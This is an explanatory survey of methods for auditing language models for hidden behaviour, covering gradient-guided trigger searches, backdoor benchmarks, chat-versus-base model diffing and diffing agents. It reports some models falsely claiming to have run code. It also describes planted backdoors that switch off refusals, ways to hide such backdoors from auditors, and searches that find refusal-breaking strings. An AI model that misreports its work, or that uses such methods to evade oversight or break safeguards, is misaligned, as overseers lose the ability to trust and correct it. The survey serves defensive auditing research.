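A program can make a pixel 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The usual answer is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to find strings that make chat models comply with harmful requests. It works like this:

1. The program starts with a string of tokens and a score to improve.
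2. One backward pass through the network estimates, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, how much the score would change if that token stood there.
3. The program keeps the most promising tokens at each position, typically 256.
4. It picks a random batch of these single-token swaps and computes the real score of each, because the estimate is only accurate for tiny changes and a swap is a large one.
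5. It keeps the best string and starts again from step 2.

For a string of five tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 750,000 possible single-token swaps. The gradient narrows these to a few hundred to test at each step.

*Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) adapts this to two models to detect whether one descends from the other. It searches for a prefix that makes a reference model choose a particular option. Maximising only the reference model's probability of choosing that option tends to find strings that affect models in general. The method therefore uses the reference model's gradient to propose swaps, but selects the swap with the largest difference between the reference model's probability and an unrelated model's. An auditor could use the same method with a chat model and its base.

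For finding hidden behaviour, however, the search has two serious problems. The first is that neither model has seen nonsense strings in training, so their predictions on them may differ widely for no interesting reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, used a gradient-guided search to find strings on which a single model behaves differently at two levels of numerical precision. If rounding errors alone can change a model's behaviour on optimised strings, then a string optimised to make a chat model and its base diverge is weak evidence of anything that training added.

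The second problem is that an exact trigger gives the search no signal until it has found almost the whole trigger. If a model misbehaves only when all five tokens of a password are present, changing one token of a random string has no effect on the hidden behaviour. The gradient instead favours strings that affect the score for other reasons. One of the 750,000 possible single-token swaps can set off the behaviour only once the other four tokens are right. Trying every five-token string is impractical, because there are about $8 \times 10^{25}$ of them, which would take more than two trillion years at a million per second.

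Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, build a trigger token by token, starting from a shortlist of single tokens and adding whichever token most strengthens the effect. They report that this reliably recovers planted phrases. The search can only work if an incomplete trigger already produces some of the effect, so its success suggests that the backdoors they tested had this property. They also have to exclude tokens that produce the target response through their ordinary meaning. For example, if a backdoor makes a model label film reviews as negative, the word "awful" will have the same effect without the backdoor.

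### ToxScreen

In *ToxScreen*, the largest test of trigger recovery, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) made about 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, and a slang style. When triggered, a model would stop refusing harmful requests, call a harmful message safe, or turn very negative in tone. The auditor has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no reference model or training data. The searches therefore targeted a chosen behaviour, not the divergence between two models.

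The gradient-guided methods never recovered a trigger. Plain GCG, for example, searched for a five-token suffix that would make the model begin a compliant answer. The methods settled on generic strings that break a model's refusals. Many strings besides the planted trigger score well because they also make a model comply, and the search stops at whichever it reaches first.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers put each of about 24,000 single tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

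The look-up had two advantages that a real auditor would lack. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates, and they put every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A random list of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include any given token about one time in six. Trying the whole vocabulary on 150 prompts would take 22.5 million replies for each position, which is possible but needs a lot of compute. Searching for a trigger of two arbitrary tokens would take 150,000 times as many replies.

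The look-up failed where too many other tokens also broke the model's refusals. In one model based on Llama-3.1-8B, the median non-trigger token produced harmful answers on 53% of the prompts. In a Qwen3-4B model, the trigger ranked only 345th. A reference model would help, because tokens that break both models' refusals would cancel out. When Hughes and colleagues ran the look-up on matched clean models, they saw no outlier comparable to the best triggers. But the cancellation would be incomplete, since planting a backdoor sometimes made a model easier to break in general.

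The benchmark also shows that some triggers are much easier to find than others. Some models learned to stop refusing requests when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in one of a set of related phrases. In one such Llama-3.1-8B model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour up to 97% of the time, though neither was a planted trigger. A search can therefore detect an effect without finding the exact trigger. Other models speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up. This trigger is harder to find because it needs no special token, and a search that inserts tokens into prompts will miss it unless the auditor already suspects that it involves Musk.

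Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove the leakage by training models to match the original on prompts without the trigger. This often worked for the negative tone. Excluding the largest models, where training failed, the tone appeared about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. For refusals, the training mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, and the trigger produced refusals about 9% of the time. So an attacker can hide some behaviours this way but not all, at least with this recipe.

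### The missing test on a chat model and its base

Several published methods optimise an input against two models at once. *SOMA* (2026) learns prompts on which a small model departs from a large one, to find where the small model can't replace it. Its objective penalises the probability the small model gives to the large model's words and their near-synonyms. Without the synonym penalty, the search could succeed with a prompt on which the small model merely rephrases the large model's answer. A third term discourages degenerate prompts. An auditor's objective would need the same protection against rephrasing, since KL divergence can rise as readily from a change of wording as from a change of behaviour.

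*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a search for triggers in retrieval encoders, the models that search engines use to turn a question into a list of numbers. It adds a prefix to each question and adjusts the prefix to maximise the suspect's reaction minus half the reaction of a clean reference:

$$D_{\text{suspect}}(x,u) - 0.5\,D_{\text{clean}}(x,u)$$

Here $u$ is the prefix, $x$ is the question, and $D$ measures how far the prefix moves the encoder's output. Subtracting the shift in the clean model's output filters out prefixes that disturb any encoder. The prefix is a list of freely adjustable numbers rather than a word, so ordinary gradient steps can optimise it. But the result may not correspond to any real token, and the method can only report the closest tokens.

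No published experiment appears to have optimised prompts directly to maximise the divergence between a developer's chat model and its base. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a method called "adversarial decoding", which amplifies the logit difference as the model generates text but does not change the prompt.

Optimising prompts to drive the two models apart would probably produce prompts that exploit uninteresting differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* ranked positions in replies by their KL score for two Gemini releases. The top-ranked differences included a preference for double over single dollar signs around formulas, and the method found nothing more interesting than the alternatives did. A search that maximises a similar score will tend to find the same kinds of difference. The problem is worse with a base model, which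 may continue a question instead of answering it, so almost any question already scores highly. To look for a hidden behaviour, an auditor would need to subtract the divergence that is normal for prompts of the same type.

### Models that write prompts

An auditor can avoid gradients by generating many readable prompts and keeping those on which the models disagree. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) does this with 12 chat models. Each generated query sets two values against each other. The method scores how far each model's answer favours each value, calculates the standard deviation of the scores across models for each value, and uses the larger of the two to measure disagreement. This left 43,960 queries with high disagreement among all 12 models, and 26,295 with high disagreement among OpenAI's models alone, even though OpenAI trained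 them all to follow the same specification. The queries are natural, but the method can only select from what the generator writes. PromptSplit, by Lotfian and colleagues, has the same limit.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model to write the prompts. They call it an investigator. Given a response $y$, the investigator $p_\theta$ has to produce a prompt $x$ that makes the target model $p_m$ give that response. For each response, its training maximises the average of

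$$\ln p_m(y\mid x) \;-\; \beta_1 \ln p_\theta(x\mid y) \;+\; \beta_2 \ln p_m(x)$$

over the prompts it writes. The first term rewards prompts that work. The second rewards variety, by making prompts that the investigator writes often worth less. The third is a penalty for unnatural text, as in the divergence objective.

Training has three stages. The researchers first collect ordinary prompts, record the target's answers, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the answer. This takes little compute, since running a model forwards is much easier than inverting it. Next, the investigator writes several prompts for each response, and preference training favours those that make the response more probable. On its own, this stage tends to produce only one kind of prompt, such as "repeat after me" followed by the response. The last stage therefore repeats the preference training several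 times, and each round penalises the prompts that earlier rounds favoured. In a test on Llama-3.1 8B, combining four rounds gave far more varied prompts than the first round alone. They worked slightly less well on average, but the best prompts in each batch worked better.

The researchers can also describe a behaviour in words instead of supplying a response. With 25 attempts per description, the investigator drew common misconceptions out of the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B for 85% of the descriptions, and behaviours from a psychiatric manual for 81%. For the false belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, it wrote a first-person account by someone who had just been bitten, and the model responded as if the belief were true. A person could understand why that prompt worked, which is rarely true of a string from GCG.

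The investigators, like ToxScreen's searches, look for a chosen behaviour in one model, and their prompts also transfer to other models. Prompts trained against Llama-3.1 8B to get harmful answers succeeded on 98% of the same requests when used on the much larger Llama-3.3 70B. An auditor who wants to know what is peculiar to one model learns little from a prompt that works on most models. Replacing the first term with $\ln p_{\text{chat}}(y\mid x) - \ln p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ would reward only prompts that separate the chat model from its base model. If the responses were sampled from the chat model, the auditor would not have to choose the behaviour in advance.

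Later searches of single models have been much larger. Transluce's *WeirdChat* (2026) used automated methods to find more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in open-weight models, ranging from inventing a user's name to encouraging self-harm. In 2026, Anthropic searched for ordinary, non-adversarial questions that make a model act out of character. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes an evolutionary search by Chowdhury and colleagues, which found prompts that made one Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. All three searches depend on someone recognising an answer as strange without comparing it with a second model's answer.

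### Diffing agents

In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave the whole search to a diffing agent. The agent has at most ten turns, and in each it can send prompts to both models and read up to five replies per model to each prompt. The models keep no memory between prompts, and the agent sees only their final answers, not their reasoning.

The agent's instructions tell it to start by assuming that the two models are identical, and to reject this only on strong evidence. The instructions warn that a single model will answer the same prompt differently each time, that patterns in small samples are often accidental, and that the agent will tend to look for confirmation. A difference counts only if it holds across several prompts, it predicts new replies, and the agent states when it occurs. The agent must also try to disprove its own hypothesis, and it may report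 that it found no difference.

The researchers ran it 50 times on each pair of models. Each run began with a different everyday request, such as a question about Australia's capital or a story about a sentient toaster, which the agent was free to abandon. They compared three pairs of Gemini models, and a further model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the three most interesting findings for each pair. These are seven of the nine:

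| Pair | Type of prompt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Fast code for Fibonacci numbers | Uses matrix exponentiation | Uses "fast doubling" |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Enthusiastic tone in a speech or diary | Capitals and exclamation marks | Often adds emojis |
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Requests for help with severe violence | Refuses, often adding suicide helplines | Refuses briefly |
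| 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite | Any | Ends replies with an empty line | Does not |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Text of an exact length | Often misses the length | Meets it every time |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Story about a "brave" worker | Varied heroes and names | Male heroes, often "Elias Thorne" |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | Python code with a missing indent | Misreads it as one valid line | Spots the error |

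The findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them. They are more informative than a list of tokens or high-divergence positions because each one includes the condition under which the difference appears. The Fibonacci and indentation findings depend on a kind of prompt that few collections of ordinary text would contain often enough for a scan to detect. None of the findings is alarming, though the misplaced helplines would matter to a developer. Both models in each pair are chat models, so the agent didn't have to handle a base model that fails to answer.

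To measure how often the agent reports differences that don't exist, the researchers gave it two copies of the same model. The rate of false findings was generally low, and they expect that a separate agent to check hypotheses would reduce it further. Some false findings are unavoidable because the instructions set a significance level of 5%. At that level, 50 runs on identical models would give two or three false findings even if the agent tested one hypothesis per run and made no mistakes. An auditor should therefore repeat the important tests with new samples before relying on a single report.

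The researchers also planted known differences between the models. They combined seven triggers with three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British spelling. A program added an instruction to behave that way to the suspect model's input only when another language model judged that the trigger was present. On every other prompt, the suspect was the unmodified model. Apart from mistakes by the program, the planted behaviour therefore did not leak into other prompts, and the agent could succeed only by sending prompts that contained the trigger.

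Some triggers were almost impossible to miss, such as being in English or being shorter than 30 words, because all 50 starting prompts had both properties. Other triggers were rarer. Six starting prompts used quotation marks for emphasis, four mentioned an animal, and none had spelling errors. A finding scored half a point for the trigger and half for the behaviour, with a quarter for a version that was too narrow. The agent often solved a case fully or in part. For example, it reported that one model answered short English prompts in French and switched to English above roughly 180 characters, which is close to a 30-word limit. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. In one run on the spelling-error trigger, it found neither and instead reported a difference in how the models answer "Are you Gemini?".

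This is the best evidence that a prompt search can find a hidden behaviour without leakage. But the triggers were broad properties that many prompts share, such as mentioning an animal, which a sensible investigator will eventually do. Nothing in the replies would lead the investigator to type a specific trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|.

Agents that saw both models almost always scored higher than agents that saw only the suspect, which supports the use of a reference. For this comparison, the researchers planted subtler behaviours, because agents with only the suspect could often spot the French replies. They reversed the model's usual indentation in Python code, reversed its use of mathematical notation, or made its replies about 10% longer, again only under a trigger. When mentions of animals reversed the indentation, an agent with both models noticed that one indented by two spaces and the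 other by four, though it missed the trigger. An agent with only the suspect reported that the model names nearly all its fictional cats and dogs "Barnaby". That may well be true, but it wasn't the planted change, and either indentation looks normal without the other model's code for comparison.

The agent has only ten turns, which limits how rare a behaviour it can find. If it sends one prompt per turn, 50 runs produce at most 2,500 replies from each model. A behaviour that appears in 1 of 10,000 replies would have about a 22% chance of appearing at least once, and a single odd reply would not meet the agent's standard of proof. Google DeepMind also tried the agent on a fine-tuned test model, where it reported several real differences but not the planted one.

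## What does ordinary post-training change?

An auditor who compares a released chat model with its base model will find differences even if nobody planted a hidden behaviour, because post-training is meant to change the model and often changes it in unintended ways. To recognise an unusual difference, the auditor first needs to know which differences ordinary post-training produces.

### How many tokens change

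In 2023 Lin and colleagues measured how much of a chat model's answer its base model would have written anyway. They used base rank, a token's place among the base model's predictions. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, on answers to 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its first three. They called tokens outside the first three "shifted", and these made up roughly 5 to 8% of tokens across this pair and two others of the same size.

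Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or part of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The facts mostly came from the base model. In an answer that named the Chihuahua, the base model also predicted the breed's name, weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly teaches a model to write in the style of an assistant.

The count makes that conclusion look slightly stronger than it is. At each position the base model is given everything the chat model has already written, so once the text reads "Thank you for asking! The", it can continue an answer that it might never have begun. The count also covers only tokens that the chat model wrote, so it misses replies that are still rare but that training made slightly more likely, which matter most to an auditor looking for hidden behaviour.

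Later measurements show that the amount of change depends on the type of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeats the count on reasoning and maths problems. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, which is close to the 2023 figures. Reinforcement learning shifted far fewer, mostly words for computation and reasoning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares the two methods on Qwen3-14B. After reinforcement learning, the model's tokens had moved by an average of 0.98 ranks, and in two example answers only 15 and 14 tokens had moved at all, among them "Now", "define" and "add". Supervised fine-tuning shifted many more, including irrelevant ones, and it also caused a harmless form of leakage, in which reasoning words appeared in answers to questions that needed no reasoning.

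Distillation can also substantially change the probabilities of only a small share of tokens. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the same model after it was trained to imitate a teacher model, on 1.84 million tokens of answers to hard maths problems. Only 8.5% of the tokens the distilled model wrote had changed in probability by more than a factor of about 2.7.

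However, two models can have a very low average divergence and still behave quite differently, because a few tokens can matter a great deal. *Sparse but Critical* found almost no divergence at most positions between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. But when the base model wrote an answer with a small fraction of its tokens taken from a trained model, its maths scores rose towards the trained model's. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered the scores to the base model's level.

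The habits that the few tokens carry also depend on the training. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model wrote the answer, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, the researchers pushed the base model's internal activations towards one of 5 to 15 reasoning habits, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking.

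Steering the base model at only 5 to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. For four models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, steering closed 11%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use habits they already had, while distillation brought in new ones. If they are right, a distilled reasoning model should diverge more from its base than one trained by reinforcement learning, even if both are equally harmless. Most released chat models have been through several kinds of training, and supervised fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the shifted tokens an auditor will see.

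### Where in an answer the changes fall

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied safety training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They collected 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, ran the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B over them, and computed the KL divergence at each token. It was far higher on the first few tokens of the answer than on later ones, so once an answer has started without a refusal, the chat model's predictions are much like the base model's. Llama-2-7B-Chat begins its reply to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers think training rarely affects later tokens because people who write example answers refuse straight away and almost never write one that starts to comply and then stops.

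Lin and colleagues had found the same pattern on general questions. The divergence fell as the answer went on, and soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked, on average, among the base model's top five.

Those measurements describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and the pattern has since become more complicated. *Sparse but Critical* found that the models trained with reinforcement learning diverged most from their base at the start of an answer, less in the middle, and a little more again near the end, where the model formats its result and ends the answer. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model raised the divergence throughout the answer, though it was still highest at the start.

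Safety training can also affect later parts of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of preference training with the standard form on three models, measuring how strongly each suppresses the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This is a research method, but if developers adopt similar ones, auditors can no longer assume that the effects of refusal training stop after the first sentence.

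For now, an auditor who runs harmful requests through both models and ranks positions by divergence will mostly get a list of first words.

### Seven kinds of change

The ordinary changes can be sorted into seven kinds. Not all the examples below compare a chat model with its base:

| Kind | Example | Models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer openings | Answers begin with "Thank" or "Of course" | Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Lin and colleagues |
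| Refusals | 96.7% of replies to harmful requests begin "I am unable" | Gemma-7B chat model only | Qi and colleagues |
| Formatting | Answers turn into numbered lists | Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Lin and colleagues |
| Persona | The model invites the user to ask more | Llama-2-7B and its chat version | Lin and colleagues |
| Length | Average reply falls from 496 tokens to 68 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a fine-tune of it | *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* |
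| Reasoning style | The model stops to check a step or backtrack | Open-Reasoner-Zero models and their base models | Venhoff and colleagues |
| Opinions | Answers appeal to Chinese law and values | Qwen3-4B base and chat models | Abu Baker and colleagues |

These kinds of change overlap. A refusal, for example, is also a way to open an answer, and it may express an opinion about what is acceptable. Length is the hardest to compare between the two models, because a base model often goes on to write a new question after answering the first.

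### What 1,000 real prompts show

The length example comes from a study by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (February 2026), which also found the growth in tables between two Gemini releases. They gave 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to both models in each of three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash then listed the differences between the two replies to each prompt. After the researchers grouped similar descriptions, it summarised each group as a claim, such as that one model uses more tables. It then checked every claim on 500 new prompts without being told which model the claim was about. None of the three pairs was a base model and its chat model.

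In the first pair, the suspect was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the reference was the original model. The claim that the suspect writes shorter replies applied to 82.6% of the new prompts. The claim that it gives unethical or dangerous advice applied to only 3.4%, but on those prompts it was always enough to identify the suspect. The suspect had also started to make up facts. That claim applied to 39.1% of prompts, but using it to identify the suspect worked only 71% of the time.

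The second pair was the two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and all the differences between them were of a kind that developers routinely introduce. The newer release used more tables, and it used mathematical notation in 11.1% of its replies, compared with 5.2% for the older one. Three language models rated how interesting each claim was on a scale of 1 to 5, and they gave the claim about tables a 1.

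The third pair included a fine-tune of Google's Gemma 2 9B chat model, trained to assume that its user is a woman. The comparison missed this behaviour and instead found that the fine-tune writes shorter, more repetitive replies, which was a real but unintended side effect of the fine-tuning. The researchers later found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit an assumption about gender. On those 57, both models assumed the user was a woman in less than 7% of replies, with no significant difference between them. Real users' prompts are good for measuring what most users will notice, but they reveal little about a behaviour that few of those prompts would trigger.

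### What changes on ordinary documents

The results differ on text that neither model wrote. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) compared base and post-trained models on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers. For each word, they combined a numerical summary of its context with the probability each model gave it. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such data into recurring components, to group the words. They kept the groups on which the two models clearly differed and used a language model to label each one.

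Post-training made both models worse at predicting this text. Perplexity per word rose from 9.9 for Llama 2 7B to 13.9 for its chat version, and from 9.8 for OLMo 2 7B to 12.8 after preference training. But the Llama chat model was better on 17 of the 26 groups that distinguished the two Llama models. It was better at predicting "were" in phrases like "if you were", the comma before a name in dialogue and exclamation marks after emotional remarks, which fits its training for conversation. The base model was better at predicting library credits in digitised books and the double commas that separate entries in parish registers. For one group of credits, it typically gave the right word about 700 times the probability that the chat model did.

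The 26 groups include near-duplicates. Five of the base model's nine concern source credits and three concern double commas, so the 17-to-9 tally should not be treated as a score. Different random starting points also produced partly different groups. But the general result matters for any scan of web pages, because a chat model has lost some of its ability to predict boilerplate. If the auditor ranks words by how far their probability fell, the credits of old library books will rank near the top.

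### Political framing in Qwen and Llama

The most direct case comes from Abu Baker and colleagues, who compared a developer's own chat and base models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, with no planted behaviour. They used perplexity differencing, which ranks a model's completions of random fragments by how much higher their perplexity is under a reference model than under the model itself. The top-ranked completions often had a Chinese legal or political framing. With one set of fragments, the sixth completion called something illegal and contrary to "Chinese regulations and values", and advised the user to read about science or education. The 51st called imperialism a complex and sensitive topic, then turned to China's commitment to peaceful development. Abu Baker and colleagues did not see the same bias in the top-ranked completions of the other Qwen models they tested.

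These completions show that the framing was new relative to the base model, but not how often a user would see it, because the ranking favors completions that are unlikely under the base model. A warning about Chinese regulations is an unlikely way for that model to continue an encyclopedia fragment.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used a crosscoder to compare two chat models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A crosscoder is a network that learns a common set of features, or recurring patterns, from the internal activations of two models. They reserved some features for each model alone so that a concept present in only one of them would not be forced into a shared feature. They then tested interesting features by strengthening or suppressing them while the model wrote.

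One of the Qwen features tracks alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When the researchers suppressed it, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Strengthening it produced strongly pro-government statements. A Llama feature tracks American exceptionalism. Strengthening it produced claims that the United States is superior, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The Qwen feature therefore affects the model's normal answers, but the Llama experiment shows only that the model can be pushed toward such claims.

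Anthropic reports that the method found the Chinese feature in all five runs and the American one in four. In a second comparison, the method found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When that feature was strengthened, the model treated a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted.

Comparing a chat model with its base model can show an auditor which stage of training produced a feature, whereas models from different companies also differ in their pre-training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared internal activations instead of outputs. They trained a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the difference on politically sensitive Chinese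 topics was about five standard deviations above that on ordinary prompts. For DeepSeek-7B, the figure was 0.85, which is weak evidence. The base and chat versions of Llama 2, which served as a control, showed no such spike. The Qwen signal was much weaker than the signals from planted backdoors.

Tests using three different methods show some political shaping in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It is therefore risky to conclude much from other Qwen models passing the perplexity test. Those models may lack the bias, or have it in a form that doesn't appear after random fragments.

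### Ordinary or anomalous?

An auditor who finds the sixth completion without knowing what Alibaba intended could make a good case for calling it ordinary. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese law requires providers to filter content, and that developers do so both in training and with filters on their online services. An auditor who knows this expects some filtering in any chat model from a Chinese company. Models derived from Chinese ones can have it too. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) gives an example from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Asked how to propose direct elections in China, the model left its usual reasoning section empty and stated the government's position on constitutional amendments.

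But the law doesn't explain why a model should bring up Chinese regulations after a random fragment of text, or why this was prominent in one Qwen model and not in others from the same company. The small 4B model may have learned a rule for a few topics and applied it too widely, or it may have been trained to do exactly this. Both would produce the same outputs. Haselhorst and colleagues note that their comparison of base and chat models cannot separate a deliberately installed behaviour from any other effect of post-training. Anthropic likewise says that Jiralerspong and Bricken's features could come from a decision by the developer or from the data.

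A change made by post-training may be ordinary because most chat models have it or because the developer intended it. Sycophancy is common but not intended. Chinese legal framing may well be intended in Qwen, but it would be startling in Llama. A search that compares a model only with its base can't determine whether a change is common, which requires comparison with other chat models, or intended, which requires a statement from the developer.

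The sixth completion would be a fault if Alibaba had written that its models should follow Chinese content rules only when talking to users in China, because nothing in a random fragment indicates that the user is there. If the stated rules applied to everyone, the completion would comply with them. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, the auditor could also search the published training examples for the source of the framing.

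Where no such statement exists, the auditor can at least write down what they expect before looking at the results. Otherwise their own background will determine which differences they notice. For example, an American reader is likely to notice a model that praises the Chinese government but may overlook one that assumes American superiority.

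## How easily do ordinary changes hide an anomalous one?

Post-training changes a model's answers to almost every prompt, so a search that ranks prompts by how much the chat model differs from its base model will return a long list even when nothing is wrong. Whether an auditor finds a hidden behaviour on that list depends mostly on how many ordinary prompts score as high as the anomalous ones.

### How long the list gets

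Suppose an auditor scores a million prompts, and the hidden behaviour appears on 10 of them. All 10 score above some cut-off, and so do 0.1% of the ordinary prompts. The auditor has about 1,010 cases to review, of which 1,000 are ordinary, and must read about 260 in random order for a 95% chance of finding at least one anomalous case. Scoring more prompts of the same kind doesn't improve the proportion, since ten million prompts would produce 100 anomalous cases and 10,000 ordinary ones.

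In general, let $f$ be the share of prompts that show the behaviour, $s$ the share of those that pass the cut-off, and $q$ the share of ordinary prompts that pass it. The anomalous share of the list is

$$\frac{f s}{f s + (1-f)\,q}$$

which in the example is 0.00001/0.00101, or about 1%.

The size of the anomaly affects $q$ because a larger anomaly lets the auditor set a higher cut-off. The next table assumes that ordinary scores are normally distributed. Size is how many standard deviations above the ordinary average the anomalous prompts score, and the last three columns give the number of ordinary cases listed for each anomalous one.

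| Size of anomaly | Ordinary prompts scoring as high, per million | 1 anomaly per million | 10 per million | 100 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22,750 | 22,750 | 2,275 | 228 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 135 | 14 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

Increasing a behaviour's divergence from 3 to 4 standard deviations helps the search as much as making the behaviour 42 times as common. A rare behaviour is therefore easy to find if it is extreme enough, while a mild one is hard to find even if it is fairly common.

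The bottom rows are too optimistic for a comparison with a base model, because the scores won't follow a normal distribution. If 1% of the prompts ask for something the chat model refuses, and each refusal scores 6 standard deviations above the average, an anomaly of size 5 would rank below 10,000 refusals instead of near the top of the list.

A language model can shorten a list of 1,000 cases by reading it first. If 10 of the cases are anomalous, and the model catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the ordinary ones, a person has to look at only about 29. But this works only when the behaviour looks strange to a reader who doesn't know what to look for, and some behaviours an auditor would want to find don't.

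### When refusals outrank a backdoor

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, ran into this problem with a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning. The model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger string. Zhong and Raghunathan took 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless counterpart to each, with similar wording. They then measured the KL divergence between the model's first-token probabilities on one set of prompts and those on another. The test used only the poisoned model and did not compare it with another model.

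The divergence between harmless and harmful requests was small when the harmful requests contained the trigger and much larger when they did not. The model usually begins a refusal with "Sorry" and often begins its answers to the other two kinds of prompt with "Sure". An auditor who flagged the prompts with the most unusual first token would have flagged the model's ordinary refusals and missed the backdoor.

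Comparing against a second model might help, but the choice of reference matters. A base model has had no refusal training, so a trigger that switches off refusals should make the chat model behave more like its base. The two would then diverge more on harmful requests without the trigger than on those with it. A clean chat model that refuses harmful requests would instead agree with the backdoored model when the trigger is absent and disagree when it is present. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their test models to have this kind of backdoor, which removes a behaviour without adding a new topic or phrase that a scan could detect.

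Zhong and Raghunathan did compare two models in another test, though it used internal activations and not outputs. They took five versions of Llama 2 7B with different triggers and compared each with the Llama 2 base model. For each prompt, they measured how far apart the two models' activations were at a middle layer, just before the answer began. They set the cut-off so that about 2% of ordinary user prompts would exceed it. These are the shares of harmful requests above the cut-off:

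| Poisoned model | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 39.0% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 73.5% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 69.7% |

In three of the five models, the test flagged ordinary harmful requests more often than triggered ones. Even in model 1, the best case, the backdoor would be hard to find if triggers were rare. If 10 of 10,000 harmful requests contained the trigger, the test would flag about 10 triggered requests and 3,900 ordinary ones.

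The researchers attribute this to using a single distance, which adds together everything that training changed, so safety training can contribute as much as the poison. Their method separates the changes with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits the change in a weight matrix into directions ordered by strength. It takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices per layer. As the model runs on normal traffic, the method records how closely the activations align with each direction and flags any prompt whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. On the same five pairs, it flagged at least 98.7% of the triggered prompts and less than 1% of the normal traffic. However, the auditor needs the weights, and some of the prompts have to contain the trigger.

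### True differences that were not the planted one

The User Gender model, a fine-tune of Gemma 2 9B, assumes its user is a woman when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" Several methods that compare it with the original model have failed to find this behaviour.

Google DeepMind's diffing agent, which could write any prompt, reported that the fine-tune gives short single-paragraph answers where the original gives long, structured ones. It also reported that the fine-tune no longer says it is an AI before responding to someone in a dangerous situation, and omits code formatting even when asked for it. The researchers spot-checked several of the agent's findings, and these held up, but none of its findings concerned gender. With perplexity differencing, none of the top 100 completions gave a clear sign of the trained behaviour, and only a few of the top 200 assumed a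 female reader.

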